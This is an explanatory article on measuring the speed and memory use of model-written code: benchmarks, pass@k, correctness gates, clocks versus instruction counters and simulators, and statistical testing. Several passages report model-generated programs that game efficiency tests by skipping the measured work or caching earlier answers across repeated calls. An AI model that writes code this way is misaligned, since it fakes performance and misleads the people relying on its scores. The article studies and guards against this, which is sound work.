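# Measuring the efficiency of AI-generated code and using the measurements to train models

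## What efficient code is and how model-written code is tested

An efficient program uses few computing resources, chiefly running time and memory, to do its job. Two programs can return the same output for every input and still differ a thousandfold in running time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a large share of new software, so the cost of running software increasingly depends on how efficient their code is. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 13 models by the speed, memory use and energy use of their code, cites Google's figures that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code in late 2024 and 75% in 2026.

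### One sum, two programs

Consider the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to N. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, use it to illustrate what a faster program looks like. Their two C++ programs differ in essentially one line:

```
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) sum += i;    // loop
sum = n * (n + 1) / 2;                    // formula
```

For N = 1,000,000, the loop does a million additions and advances and checks a counter for each one. The formula uses one addition, one multiplication and one division for any N.

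Both programs use the same amount of memory, since each holds only a few numbers at a time. A third program could build a list of the numbers from 1 to N and then add them up. Its running time would grow with N, as the loop's does, but its memory use would grow too. At four bytes per number, a list of a million numbers takes up about four megabytes.

Computer scientists describe this kind of growth with big-O notation. A running time T(N) is O(f(N)) if there are constants c and N₀ such that T(N) ≤ c·f(N) for every N ≥ N₀. The loop is O(N), or linear, so doubling N roughly doubles its time. The formula is O(1), or constant. A program that compares every item in a list with every other item is O(N²), so doubling the list roughly quadruples its time. The same notation works for memory, where the list-building program is O(N) and the loop and the formula are O(1). Big-O gives only an upper bound,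 so the formula is also O(N), but people normally quote the tightest bound they know.

A program can take very different amounts of time on inputs of the same size. Insertion sort, which puts a list in order one item at a time, takes O(N) time on an already sorted list and O(N²) time on a badly shuffled one. People usually quote the worst case. This growth rate, with the constants left out, is called the program's asymptotic complexity.

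Asymptotic complexity usually describes the source code, but the processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, gave a summing loop much like the one above to two common compilers, GCC and Clang. GCC kept the loop but made it handle two numbers in each pass. Clang replaced the loop with a version of the closed formula, which turned an O(N) program into an O(1) program. Timing the two C++ programs on a large N could therefore show a wide gap with GCC and almost none with Clang.

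### Why constant factors still matter

Big-O notation ignores the constant c, and for many real programs c decides whether the thing is usable. A standard demonstration comes from an MIT course on performance engineering. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, multiplies two square tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers with the schoolbook method, which is O(n³) and here needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives the full series of times on the same machine, which has 18 processor cores:

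| Version | Running time (seconds) | Times faster than Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 18 |
| C, loops in a better order | 177.68 | 118 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 54.63 | 385 |
| The same, on all cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Reorganised for cache and vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Every row of the table is a cubic-time program, but the first takes almost six hours and the last less than half a second. Some of the difference comes from the language, because a Python interpreter executes the program statement by statement while C runs directly as machine code. Loop order also matters. The multiplication has three loops that can be nested in any order without changing the result, yet the slowest order took 3,056.63 seconds and the fastest 177.68. A processor fetches memory in short contiguous blocks and keeps recent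 blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. The fastest order reads matrix elements that are next to each other in memory. The slowest repeatedly jumps a whole matrix row ahead, which raises the miss rate in the last level of cache from 1.0% to 15.4%.

On small inputs, constant factors can also make the program with the worse big-O faster. A program that takes 100·N steps is slower than one that takes N² steps on every input shorter than 100. Introsort, for example, is O(N log N) but uses insertion sort on short stretches of the list, although insertion sort has the worse growth rate. A claim that one program is faster than another therefore needs an input size, and usually a machine and a compiler as well. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* that tests with very small inputs will miss real improvements, since an O(n³) method and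 an O(n²) method both finish within microseconds when n is 4.

### The anatomy of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Each task starts from a description in words. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. One problem asks for a function that returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Its description includes examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the answer is 12 because positions are counted from zero. Each problem also has correctness tests, which are further inputs with their expected outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

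An efficiency benchmark also needs a reference solution, a known correct program for the same task, to time the generated program against. Le and colleagues list a second, deliberately optimised solution in the four benchmarks they study. This solution is meant to prove that the task leaves room for improvement, and a generated program does not have to beat it.

The model receives the description and replies with text, and a script extracts the code. In PerfArena, the script takes the first code block labeled with the requested language. If the language needs a compiler, the compiler runs next, outside the timed part. The program then runs on the test inputs, and a checker compares its outputs with the expected ones. Requiring an exact match would reject some correct programs, because they may list the same items in a different order or round the last digit of a fraction differently. Rua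 and colleagues accept alternative orderings where the task allows them, and on two numerical tasks they accept any number within a millionth of the reference output.

The tests run in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the program away from the rest of the machine. Generated programs are often wrong and nobody reads them before they run, so a faulty or malicious one might delete files or send data over the network. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, software that imitates the host machine's resources for the program, and added firewall rules that blocked every network connection except those needed to control the experiment.

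Finally, a test needs a time limit, because a program with a faulty loop may never stop, and from outside it looks the same as one that is merely slow. The limit is also a crude test of efficiency. PerfArena's possible verdicts include "Time Limit Exceeded" and "Memory Limit Exceeded" alongside "Wrong Answer", "Runtime Error" and "Compile Error", so a program that uses too much time or memory fails the correctness test. The test doesn't distinguish between correct programs that stay within the limits, so the loop and the formula both pass.

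The tester measures a program only after it passes the correctness tests. The inputs used for measurement, called the workload, often differ from the test inputs. Correctness tests should cover odd cases such as an empty list, while a workload has to make the program run long enough for a difference in running time to be measurable.

### pass@k, speedup and the correctness gate

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same description can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard measure of correctness takes this into account. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k programs per task and count the tasks with a success, but the result varies a lot from one trial to another. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of programs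 for each task (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. Suppose 3 out of 10 programs are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.3. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the five attempts are instead treated as independent draws with a success rate of 0.3, which gives 0.83 in this example.

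The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model that HumanEval was built to test, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score applies only when someone has the tests and can pick out the program that works. It is also only as reliable as those tests, a limitation that *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists for scoring programs by running them in general.

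The basic measure of speed is the speedup, which is the old or reference running time divided by the new one. If the reference solution takes 12 seconds and the generated program takes 3, the speedup is 4. A value below 1 means that the new program is slower. A speedup means little without its baseline, because a fourfold improvement over a careless program is much easier to achieve than one over an expert's. Some authors also report the inverse. When Rua and colleagues give a ratio of 1.6, the program takes 1.6 times as long as the baseline.

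Speedup alone would be a very bad score, because a program that prints 0 and stops will run faster than almost any genuine solution to almost any task. Weighting speed against correctness doesn't fix this, since a program that skips the work can be fast enough to offset any penalty for wrong answers. Efficiency benchmarks therefore use a correctness gate, which gives a program no credit for speed unless it passes the correctness tests.

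The gate matters for honest attempts too, because the faster method can often fail in ways the slower one doesn't. In the C++ example, the variable n is an int, which on ordinary machines holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. For N = 50,000 the sum is 1,250,025,000, which fits, but the formula multiplies 50,000 by 50,001 before halving, and the product, 2,500,050,000, is too large. With 32-bit integers throughout, the loop is right and the formula fails for every N from 46,341 to 65,535. (The code that Clang produced for Godbolt avoids this by multiplying in a 64-bit register.) A test suite that stopped at N = 1,000 would pass both programs and rank the faulty one higher because it is faster.

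The check is only as reliable as its tests. Among the PerfArena programs that had passed it, Rua and colleagues found four for the binary-trees task that skipped the work the benchmark was meant to measure.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score programs that fail tests. Shypula and colleagues have models rewrite an existing program. If a rewrite fails any test, they record a speedup of 1.0, because the user can always keep the old program. PerfArena leaves failed programs out of the speed comparison and counts them only in pass@1. Failing the hard tasks therefore doesn't lower a model's speed ranking in PerfArena, so readers have to look at both the speed ranking and pass@1.

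### From correctness to efficiency

Early evaluations of generated code measured how closely its text resembled a reference solution. This works badly for programs because two correct ones can look very different, as the loop and the formula do even though they compute the same sum. Chen and colleagues found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs on HumanEval overlapped heavily, and after 2021 running tests became the normal method. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on HumanEval have since risen from single digits to over 95%, so the benchmark now does little to distinguish good models from each other.

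From 2023 on, researchers also measured speed and memory use. Shypula and colleagues' dataset, which pairs slower and faster C++ programs, was among the first, and EffiBench, Mercury and EvalPerf followed in 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that EffiBench tested 42 models on problems from the exercise site LeetCode and that the generated code was generally slower than the reference solutions. Many of these benchmarks, as Le and colleagues point out, reuse tasks from correctness benchmarks, along with their inputs, which were not chosen to strain a program. Most also use only short, self-contained problems. *PerfCodeBench* (2026), one of the more recent attempts to go further, uses optimisation tasks from systems software in several languages.

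### What the measurements are for

The most visible use of efficiency measurements is ranking models. In PerfArena, 12 of the 13 models pass more than 90% of their attempts at the LeetCode problems, so correctness hardly separates them. But the slowest model's correct programs take on average 1.6 times as long to run as the fastest model's, which matters to a developer who will run the code many times.

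Measurements can also guide the revision of a single program without changing the model. Someone runs the program, gives the model the code and its measured time, asks for a faster version, and keeps the new version if it passes the tests and runs faster than the original.

Training changes the model, and it takes two main forms. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its output resembles them. Shypula and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 77,000 pairs of programs, one slower and one faster, which they selected by measured running time. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts, gives each one a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can depend directly on running time. Measurement noise, which can make a program look faster than an identical copy,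 then affects what the model learns, as do any gaps in the correctness tests.

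## Measuring running time with clocks, instruction counters and simulators

A speedup is calculated from two running times, so an error in either one affects the score. Testers can read a clock before and after the run, or use the operating system's record of how much processor time the program used. They can also count the machine instructions the program completes, or run it on a software model of a processor. Instruction counts and simulation results are only proxies for time on a real machine, but unlike clock readings, they are almost the same on every run.

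### Wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, including any waiting. It is what the program's user experiences, and measuring it takes no special equipment. It also depends on what else is happening on the machine, such as other programs sharing the processor, a disk responding late, or the processor slowing down because it is hot.

Short runs are the hardest to time. In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran each of their correct programs five times on an otherwise idle desktop computer, and running times varied more, relative to their mean, for the shorter runs. One call to a LeetCode solution may last only microseconds, far less time than the language's runtime takes to start. Rua and colleagues therefore call each solution repeatedly on the same input for 1.5 seconds. They ignore the first 30%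 of that time, so that caches can fill and just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs, can settle. They then divide the remaining time by the number of calls completed in it to get the average time per call.

When a test runs a program repeatedly, a program that remembers its earlier answers looks much faster than it is. In one such case, the measured time per call was 31 nanoseconds in Java and 2.5 microseconds in C++. Among 8,720 programs, 31 were found to do this, too few to change which models led the ranking.

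Running each program seven times on an otherwise idle machine gave a median coefficient of variation of 1.3% for the LeetCode problems and 2.8% for a set of longer programs. Checking and measuring the LeetCode solutions took 246 hours of machine time, about six times as long as generating them. LeetCode's online judge also reports running times, but when Rua and colleagues submitted each program to it five times, the longest reported time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case.

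### Timing a program against itself

Shypula and colleagues measured how large a speedup noise alone can produce. They used Hyperfine, a tool for timing programs, on 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical, so every speedup should have been 1. The mean was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91.

The 1.91 figure describes only the most extreme pairs, although *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an efficiency benchmark for model-written Python code, cites it as how much two timings of one program can differ. Shypula and colleagues count an edit as an improvement if it cuts running time by more than 10%, a speedup of about 1.11. By that standard, the average pair of identical programs would have counted as an improvement.

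Part of the excess over 1 comes from averaging ratios. Suppose two runs of the same program take 1 second and 2 seconds. The speedup is 2 or 0.5, depending on which run counts as the old program, and the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Random noise therefore raises the average speedup even when it is equally likely to slow either program.

### Processor time

Processor time, or CPU time, counts only the time that processor cores spend executing the program. It excludes time spent waiting for a disk, a network or a turn on the processor. If a program uses several cores at once, their times add up, so four cores working for one second make four seconds of processor time. The operating system already keeps the total, so reading it adds almost no overhead.

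Some noise remains because programs on the same machine compete for memory and cache space, and because a core's clock frequency changes with load and temperature. Shypula and colleagues built their dataset from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions that lists a processor time for each one. They found two submissions with identical code whose listed times differed by a factor of 2.44, and they remeasured the whole dataset by simulation.

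Three factors determine processor time:

$$\text{processor time} = \text{instruction count} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{cycle time}$$

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. At 3 GHz there are three billion cycles per second, so each lasts a third of a nanosecond. Cycles per instruction is an average over the whole run, and it can be below 1 because a modern core can complete several instructions in one cycle. Take two programs that do the same job at 3 GHz:

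| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.0 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Cycles per instruction | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Cycles | 1.0 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Processor time | 0.33 s | 0.60 s |

Program B completes a quarter fewer instructions than program A but uses 1.8 times as much processor time. Its speedup over A is therefore 1.33 when measured by instruction count and 0.56 when measured by processor time.

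### Counting instructions

Processors have built-in counters for events such as completed instructions and cache misses, and on Linux the perf tool reads them. The instruction counter leaves out work the processor starts on a guess and then discards. It also doesn't increase while the program waits, which removes most of the noise found in clock measurements.

Liu and colleagues read the counter just before and just after the code they want to measure. This adds little overhead, and they report that repeated runs differ by at most a few hundred instructions, in programs that may execute billions. Their benchmark, EvalPerf, has 121 tasks and measures up to ten solutions for each, which takes about 15 minutes or less for most models.

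To test how stable instruction counts are, Peng and colleagues ran known correct solutions from four benchmarks 12 times each, dropped the highest and lowest readings, and computed the coefficient of variation of the other ten. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python functions, while CodeContests and APPS contain competition problems. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with five runs per program, mostly on C++ solutions to competition problems.

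| Source | Programs | Variation in instruction count | Variation in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | HumanEval | 0.005% | 5.65% |
| Peng and colleagues | MBPP | 0.004% | 5.31% |
| Peng and colleagues | CodeContests | 0.003% | 2.37% |
| Peng and colleagues | APPS | 0.003% | 2.47% |
| Yang and colleagues | Competition problems | 0.03% | 12% |

Yang and colleagues think input and output cause most of the variation in the running times they measured, since many of the programs have to read thousands of kilobytes.

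The gap can be even wider on a busy machine. tak's *The experiment*, a page of documentation for a tool that catches slowdowns in software, compares a quiet machine with one under heavy load. Median wall-clock times moved by roughly 150% and median instruction counts by at most 0.035%. (These counts come from Cachegrind, which runs the program in software and counts instructions there, so it needs no hardware counter.)

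The same program can have different instruction counts on different machines because the hardware and software settings differ. Liu and colleagues therefore run the reference solutions on the same machine as the new program and score the new program only by its rank among them. Across four machines, the scores of the three models they tested had a coefficient of variation of at most 0.4%. On AMD's Zen processors, one hardware feature can also make the counter overcount by unpredictable amounts, and turning that feature off requires administrator rights.

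### What an instruction count misses

Peng and colleagues use the identity above to justify counting instructions. They treat cycles per instruction and cycle time as properties of the machine, so only the instruction count depends on the program. But cycles per instruction also depends on the program, as A and B show.

Instruction counts and running times had a correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 on one machine, which supports using the counts. This shows that programs with far more instructions take far longer. But when programs differ widely in instruction count, the correlation can be this high even if the counts often fail to identify the faster of two similar programs. The programs were also all in Python, where most of the instructions belong to the interpreter, and that probably keeps cycles per instruction fairly even across programs. Compiled programs don't have an interpreter to even out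 this ratio.

Cache misses are the most familiar reason the factor changes. An instruction that finds its data in the nearest cache takes a few cycles, while one that has to fetch it from main memory can take hundreds. Changing the loop order made a 17-fold difference to the running time of the MIT matrix multiplication, but it would hardly change the instruction count.

Running time also depends on how long instructions wait for each other's results. Dutilleul, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis*, describe a loop that multiplies numbers and adds the results to a running total. On a recent Intel processor it reached 12.8 billion arithmetic operations per second, out of a possible 153.6 billion. A standard profiling method attributed part of the slowness to memory, so they moved one of the loop's two memory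 reads outside the loop. Each pass then needed fewer instructions, but the speed did not change. Every addition had to wait four cycles for the previous total, and the processor had been doing the memory reads during that wait. By their analysis, it could have done up to seven more reads in the same time.

Instruction counts tend to exaggerate the speedup from vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit vector register holds eight 32-bit numbers, so a vectorised loop may need only about an eighth of the arithmetic instructions. Its running time often falls by much less, for instance because memory can't deliver the numbers fast enough. *AutoVecCoder* (2026), which trains models to write vector instructions explicitly, therefore scores them by real time. It divides the running time of the ordinary version by that of the vectorised one, on the same inputs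 and hardware.

Parallel threads have the opposite effect, shortening the running time without reducing the total work. Using all 18 cores made the MIT program about 18 times faster, but neither processor time nor an instruction count summed over the threads reflects this speedup. This matters for generated code too, since Rua and colleagues note that some of the fastest programs in their tests use both of the machine's cores.

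A program completes no instructions while it waits for a disk or a network, so an instruction count can miss almost all of the time spent on slow input and output. Some testers also count only the program's own instructions, not those the operating system executes on its behalf, which leaves out part of the work of reading and writing files.

### Simulating the processor

gem5 is a simulator that models a computer in detail, including the processor's internal stages, its caches and its memory, and reports how long a program would take on it. The load on the real machine doesn't enter into the result. A deterministic program therefore gets the same time on every run, and two identical programs get a speedup of exactly 1. Shypula and colleagues chose gem5 for this reason and had it simulate an Intel Skylake processor. Other researchers can reproduce the times without owning the chip, and the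 same method works for ARM or RISC-V processors.

Simulation is very slow. Dutilleul and colleagues measured gem5 at 0.11 million simulated instructions per second. At that rate, program A, which takes a third of a second on a real processor, would take about five hours. Shypula and colleagues ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label their dataset, with a limit of two minutes each, and excluded test cases that exceeded it. At 0.11 million instructions per second, two minutes covers some 13 million instructions, which a real processor executes in a few milliseconds. Simulation therefore favours small inputs, where a better algorithm shows the least advantage. The time limit also reintroduces a little noise, because the load on the machine running the simulator affects whether a simulation finishes in time.

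A simulator can report the same time on every run and still be wrong. Dutilleul and colleagues compared the simulator gem5 with a real Skylake-type processor on 228 numerical programs and found that its cycle counts were off by 87% on average. They trace this partly to how gem5 splits instructions into smaller internal steps, and partly to its lack of a model of the cache that stores those steps. gem5 ranked the programs more accurately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical.

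These figures come from researchers who were presenting a rival simulator, and they may not carry over to other chips. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) summarises earlier studies of ARM hardware, one of which found errors between 1.39% and 17.94% and another an average error of 8%. When a speedup is calculated, the error cancels if both times are too long by the same factor. It remains if the two programs depend on different parts of the processor, for example if one depends on memory and the other on arithmetic.

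gem5 also handles some programs poorly or not at all. The version that Dutilleul and colleagues tested supports only Intel's older SSE vector instructions, which work on four 32-bit numbers at a time, so they had to compile their programs without the newer ones. Liu and colleagues write that simulators are awkward to set up for interpreted languages such as Python, which most code-generation benchmarks use.

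### Choosing between repeatability and real time

Real time matters because it is how long users wait, but it varies from run to run, which can hide small differences. Instruction counters and simulators vary less, so they can detect smaller changes. In *What is perf.rust-lang.org measuring and why is "instructions:u" the default?*, a discussion about measuring the speed of the Rust compiler, one participant calls wall time "the ultimate metric" but says that changes below 1% are hard to detect with it, while instruction counts can reliably reveal a change of 0.3%.

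Instruction counts work well for a compiler because its developers compare two nearly identical versions of one program, so the number of cycles per instruction barely changes. Counts are similarly useful for checking how one function behaves as its input grows. *Testing the compiler optimizations your code relies on* uses them to test whether a function takes constant time, but warns that they are less reliable for comparing different implementations.

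An efficiency benchmark usually compares different implementations, and the identity shows when instruction counts can still rank them correctly. At the same clock frequency, the program that executes fewer instructions uses less processor time unless its cycles per instruction are higher by a larger factor. A executes 1.33 times as many instructions as B, but B needs 2.4 times as many cycles for each, so B is slower despite its lower count. If A executed a hundred times as many instructions, as it might with a worse algorithm, B would almost certainly be faster. Counts are therefore a good choice for single-threaded programs that differ mainly in their algorithms, especially on shared machines, where clock times are unreliable. They also suit training, where thousands of programs need a score and few can run alone on a machine. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*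 (2025) uses them in reinforcement learning to keep the effects of operating-system scheduling out of the reward.

Real time is the right measure when the gain comes from caches, vector instructions, parallel threads or faster input and output, and for any claim about how long users will wait. Such a claim is credible only if it is based on repeated runs on an isolated machine. Simulation is worthwhile for small workloads when other laboratories must be able to reproduce the exact numbers or when the target processor isn't available.

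Where the budget allows, recording both time and instructions is better than recording either alone. The benchmark service for the OCaml programming language does this, as *Sandmark Nightly Service now reports Instructions Retired along with Time* explains. If a compiler change adds two instructions to the start of every function, the instruction count shows how many extra instructions a program executes, and the running time shows whether they slow it down.

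## Noise, hardware differences and deciding which program is faster

Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time, so a tester has to compare repeated timings of programs A and B to decide which is faster. Some of the variation is random noise from scheduling, cache state and other jobs. If this noise is independent from run to run, its effect on the average shrinks as the number of runs grows.

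Systematic bias favours the same program in every run, so more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. A tester can easily introduce it by accident, for example by running program A fifty times on a cool laptop and then program B fifty times after the laptop has heated up and slowed down. B will then look slower than it is.

### Measurement bias

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed that bias can come from details that hardly anyone records. They tested whether GCC's optimisation level O3 makes programs faster than O2, using 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard suite for comparing computers. They followed good practice, with nearly idle machines, local disks and repeated runs. Then they varied two things that should not matter.

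One factor was link order, the order in which a linker joins the compiled pieces of a program, which determines where each piece sits in memory. For perlbench, a version of the Perl interpreter, the speedup of optimization level O3 over O2 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 across 33 link orders, so O3 slowed the program down with one order and sped it up with another. Each figure came from five runs at each level and had a narrow confidence interval. Repeating the runs with the same link order would have confirmed the first result, even if another order would have reversed it.

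The other was the size of the environment, the text settings, such as the user's name and home directory, that a Unix system passes to every program it starts. Mytkowicz and colleagues lengthened one setting that the programs never used. For the program lbm, the speedup of O3 ranged from 0.88 to 1.09 depending on the setting's length. Unix loads these settings into memory ahead of the stack, where a program keeps its local variables. A longer setting shifts the stack, which changes how the variables line up with the processor's caches and other internal buffers. When the researchers fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the settings into another part of its memory.

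Most programs were less sensitive than these two. For the median program, the gap between the best and worst link order was 0.02 on a Core 2 processor and 0.08 on a Pentium 4. Intel's compiler produced similar bias. The bias also appeared on a simulated processor, where the speedup for one program ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, so simulation removes random noise but not this bias.

Averaging over many programs didn't solve the problem either, because the average speedup of the whole suite still varied by 7% across 66 setups. Varying the setup on purpose and treating it as another source of random noise worked better. Across combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, perlbench had a mean speedup of 1.007 ± 0.003. The real benefit of O3 was therefore under 1%, although a single setup could have shown a loss of 8% or a gain of 10%. The median speedup in the research papers that Mytkowicz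 and colleagues surveyed was 10%, and none of those papers dealt with the problem adequately.

A model's rewrite changes a program's memory layout along with its algorithm, so a speedup of a few percent may come from either, though a tenfold speedup is too large to come from the layout change alone.

### The mean, the median and the minimum

Suppose program A takes 100, 102, 103, 104 and 130 ms in five runs, and program B takes 95, 96, 97, 99 and 125 ms. The tester has to reduce each list to one number before calculating a speedup.

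| Estimate | A (ms) | B (ms) | Speedup of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 107.8 | 102.4 | 1.053 |
| Median | 103 | 97 | 1.062 |
| Minimum | 100 | 95 | 1.053 |

The ratios of the means, medians and minimums nearly agree here only because each program had one slow run of about the same size. If B's slow run had taken 98 ms instead of 125, the ratio of the means would have been 1.11, while the medians and minimums would not have changed.

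Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, argue for the minimum. Interruptions, cache misses caused by other programs and similar events can delay a program but can't make it finish early. If t is the time the program would take undisturbed, run i takes

$$T_i = t + E_i, \qquad E_i \ge 0,$$

and the smallest T is the one with the smallest error. The mean contains the average delay, and the median contains a typical one.

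They timed a short function in the Julia programming language in 100 trials of 10,000 measurements each. The results fell into two clusters, and nothing obvious predicted which cluster a trial would land in. Means and medians jumped between two values from trial to trial, while the minimum stayed close to a single value. For other functions, the mean drifted upward over time. The Julia developers use the minimum in an automatic service that checks proposed changes against more than 1,300 benchmarks. The service has caught dozens of serious slowdowns, which they define as a rise of at least 30% in the minimum time.

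Chen and Revels name two exceptions to this argument. A processor that temporarily raises its clock frequency makes a program finish early, so they assume that the tester has set the machine to maximum performance. And if the delays are smaller than the timer's own error, the minimum may be too low. They also show that timing many runs together and dividing by the number of runs reduces the effect of the timer's error, but doesn't remove a delay that recurs in every run. The total delay grows in proportion to the number of runs, so the average stays too high.

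Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, replies that the case for using the minimum time depends on noise that is sparse and memoryless, meaning that some runs escape it and that one disturbance doesn't make the next more likely. Heat is a counterexample, because a processor that stays hot for the whole session slows every run, including the fastest. Taking the minimum of ten runs also doesn't correct for the effect of link order, which is the same in all ten.

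The three estimates also have different uses. Someone who pays for machine time cares about the mean, because the bill includes the slow runs. The minimum is closer to the time the code itself takes, so it suits a developer checking whether an edit made a function slower.

### Choosing between programs

Melis argues that nobody can reliably estimate a program's absolute running time without making assumptions about the machine's hidden state, which includes its temperature, cache contents and background jobs. But a tester who only has to choose the faster program doesn't need the absolute time. If a hot processor adds 10% to every run, A's time rises from 100 ms to 110 ms and B's from 95 ms to 104.5 ms, so the speedup is still 1.053. The bias doesn't change which program is faster as long as it adds the same amount or the same percentage to both times.

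For this to work, the runs of A and B have to come from the same session and be mixed together. A common way to mix them is in blocks that each contain one run of each program in random order, so a slow drift in temperature affects both about equally. Melis shows that such small blocks can leave a bias that adding more blocks doesn't remove. When A runs second in its block, the run before it was always B. When A runs first, the run before it was A or B with equal probability. Overall, three quarters of A's runs come right after a run of B, and three quarters of B's come right after a run of A. If A leaves the machine hotter than B does, the extra heat slows B more often than A.

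Melis proposes tossing a coin before every run to decide which program goes next. Shuffling all the runs in one large block also works. With either method, the error in the measured difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n runs, even if the noise is as bad as possible, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. In that worst case, about 30 runs of each program, ordered by coin toss, keep the error below half the largest possible disturbance with 90% confidence. The single large block needs considerably more. If the data can't separate the two programs, the tester can correctly decline to name a winner.

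The requirement that the machine's state affect both programs equally is not always met. A busy disk slows a program that reads files but not one that only calculates. Memory layout also affects programs differently, and running them in random order does not correct for this. An experiment has to hold such factors fixed or vary them at random, as Mytkowicz and colleagues did with link order.

### A Mann–Whitney test on five runs

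B was faster than A by all three estimates, but with only five runs of each, that could be luck. The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if the programs were equally fast. It uses only the order of the times, so the result would be the same if A's slowest run had taken 500 ms instead of 130 ms.

The test compares every run of A with every run of B, which makes 25 pairs. A was faster in four of them, because its runs of 100, 102, 103 and 104 ms were shorter than B's run of 125 ms. B was faster in the other 21. The test statistic U is the smaller count, 4.

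If the programs were equally fast, and the runs independent, each way of distributing the ten ranks between A and B would be equally likely. There are 252 ways to choose which five ranks belong to A. A wins no pairs in one of them, one pair in one, two pairs in two, three pairs in three and four pairs in five. That makes 12 arrangements at least as favourable to B as the observed one, and another 12 are equally favourable to A:

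$$p = \frac{12 + 12}{252} \approx 0.095$$

The usual threshold for p is 0.05, so the five runs of each program don't show that the 5% difference in means is real, but they don't show that the programs are equally fast either. If ten runs of each had followed the same pattern, p would have been about 0.01. With three runs of each, p cannot fall below 0.1, even if every run of B is faster than every run of A.

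A t-test, which compares means, gives a p of about 0.5 on the same ten timings because the two slow runs greatly increase the spread. Whichever test testers use, they should fix the number of runs in advance. Adding runs until p falls below 0.05 will eventually give a statistically significant difference even between identical programs.

### SWE-Opt's protocol

Two studies from 2026 show how far testers now go to control noise. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, built a benchmark from 102 optimisations that experts had made to three Python data libraries. They compare the old and new versions of each function as follows:

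1. They choose how many calls to time together. On the old version, they make three untimed calls, time up to ten more and take the median. From this they calculate how many calls fill about a third of a second, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 1,000. Both versions then use the same number.
2. They start a fresh container, a closed software environment with its own copy of the libraries, and tie it to one processor core. They make 5 to 12 warm-up calls, stopping once the last four have a coefficient of variation below 8%.
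3. They time a batch of calls, restoring the input data before each one, and keep the median.
4. They repeat step 3 at least five times, until the 90% confidence interval for the mean is no wider than 10% of the mean. Memory measurements have to meet the same condition. Sampling stops in any case after 12 batches or about 30 seconds.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 in further fresh containers and discard outliers, both within each container and among the containers.
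6. They calculate the relative width of the confidence interval within containers and between containers, for each version. The largest of these four widths counts as the noise, and a change in running time counts only if it is at least twice as large.

If the largest width is 5%, a 12% change counts but an 8% change doesn't. Fresh containers are needed because some conditions, such as memory layout, may stay the same while a container runs. A thousand timings inside one container could then be close to each other but all off by the same amount.

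The filter still lets most real improvements through, since the experts' edits pass it for running time in 93.1% of the tasks. But the noise estimate is somewhat too low, because Sarıkayak and colleagues calculate the interval from the normal distribution even though a container may contribute as few as five batches. With five batches, the t distribution, which allows for small samples, would make the interval about 30% wider. The researchers also ran everything on one MacBook Pro, so their protocol controls noise on that laptop but wasn't tested on other processors.

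### Reserved cores and repository patches

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, looked for much smaller differences. They had four models write patches for reported bugs from SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, two collections of real problems in Python projects, and examined whether patches that fix the same bug run at different speeds. These benchmarks have no performance workloads, so the researchers timed the test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

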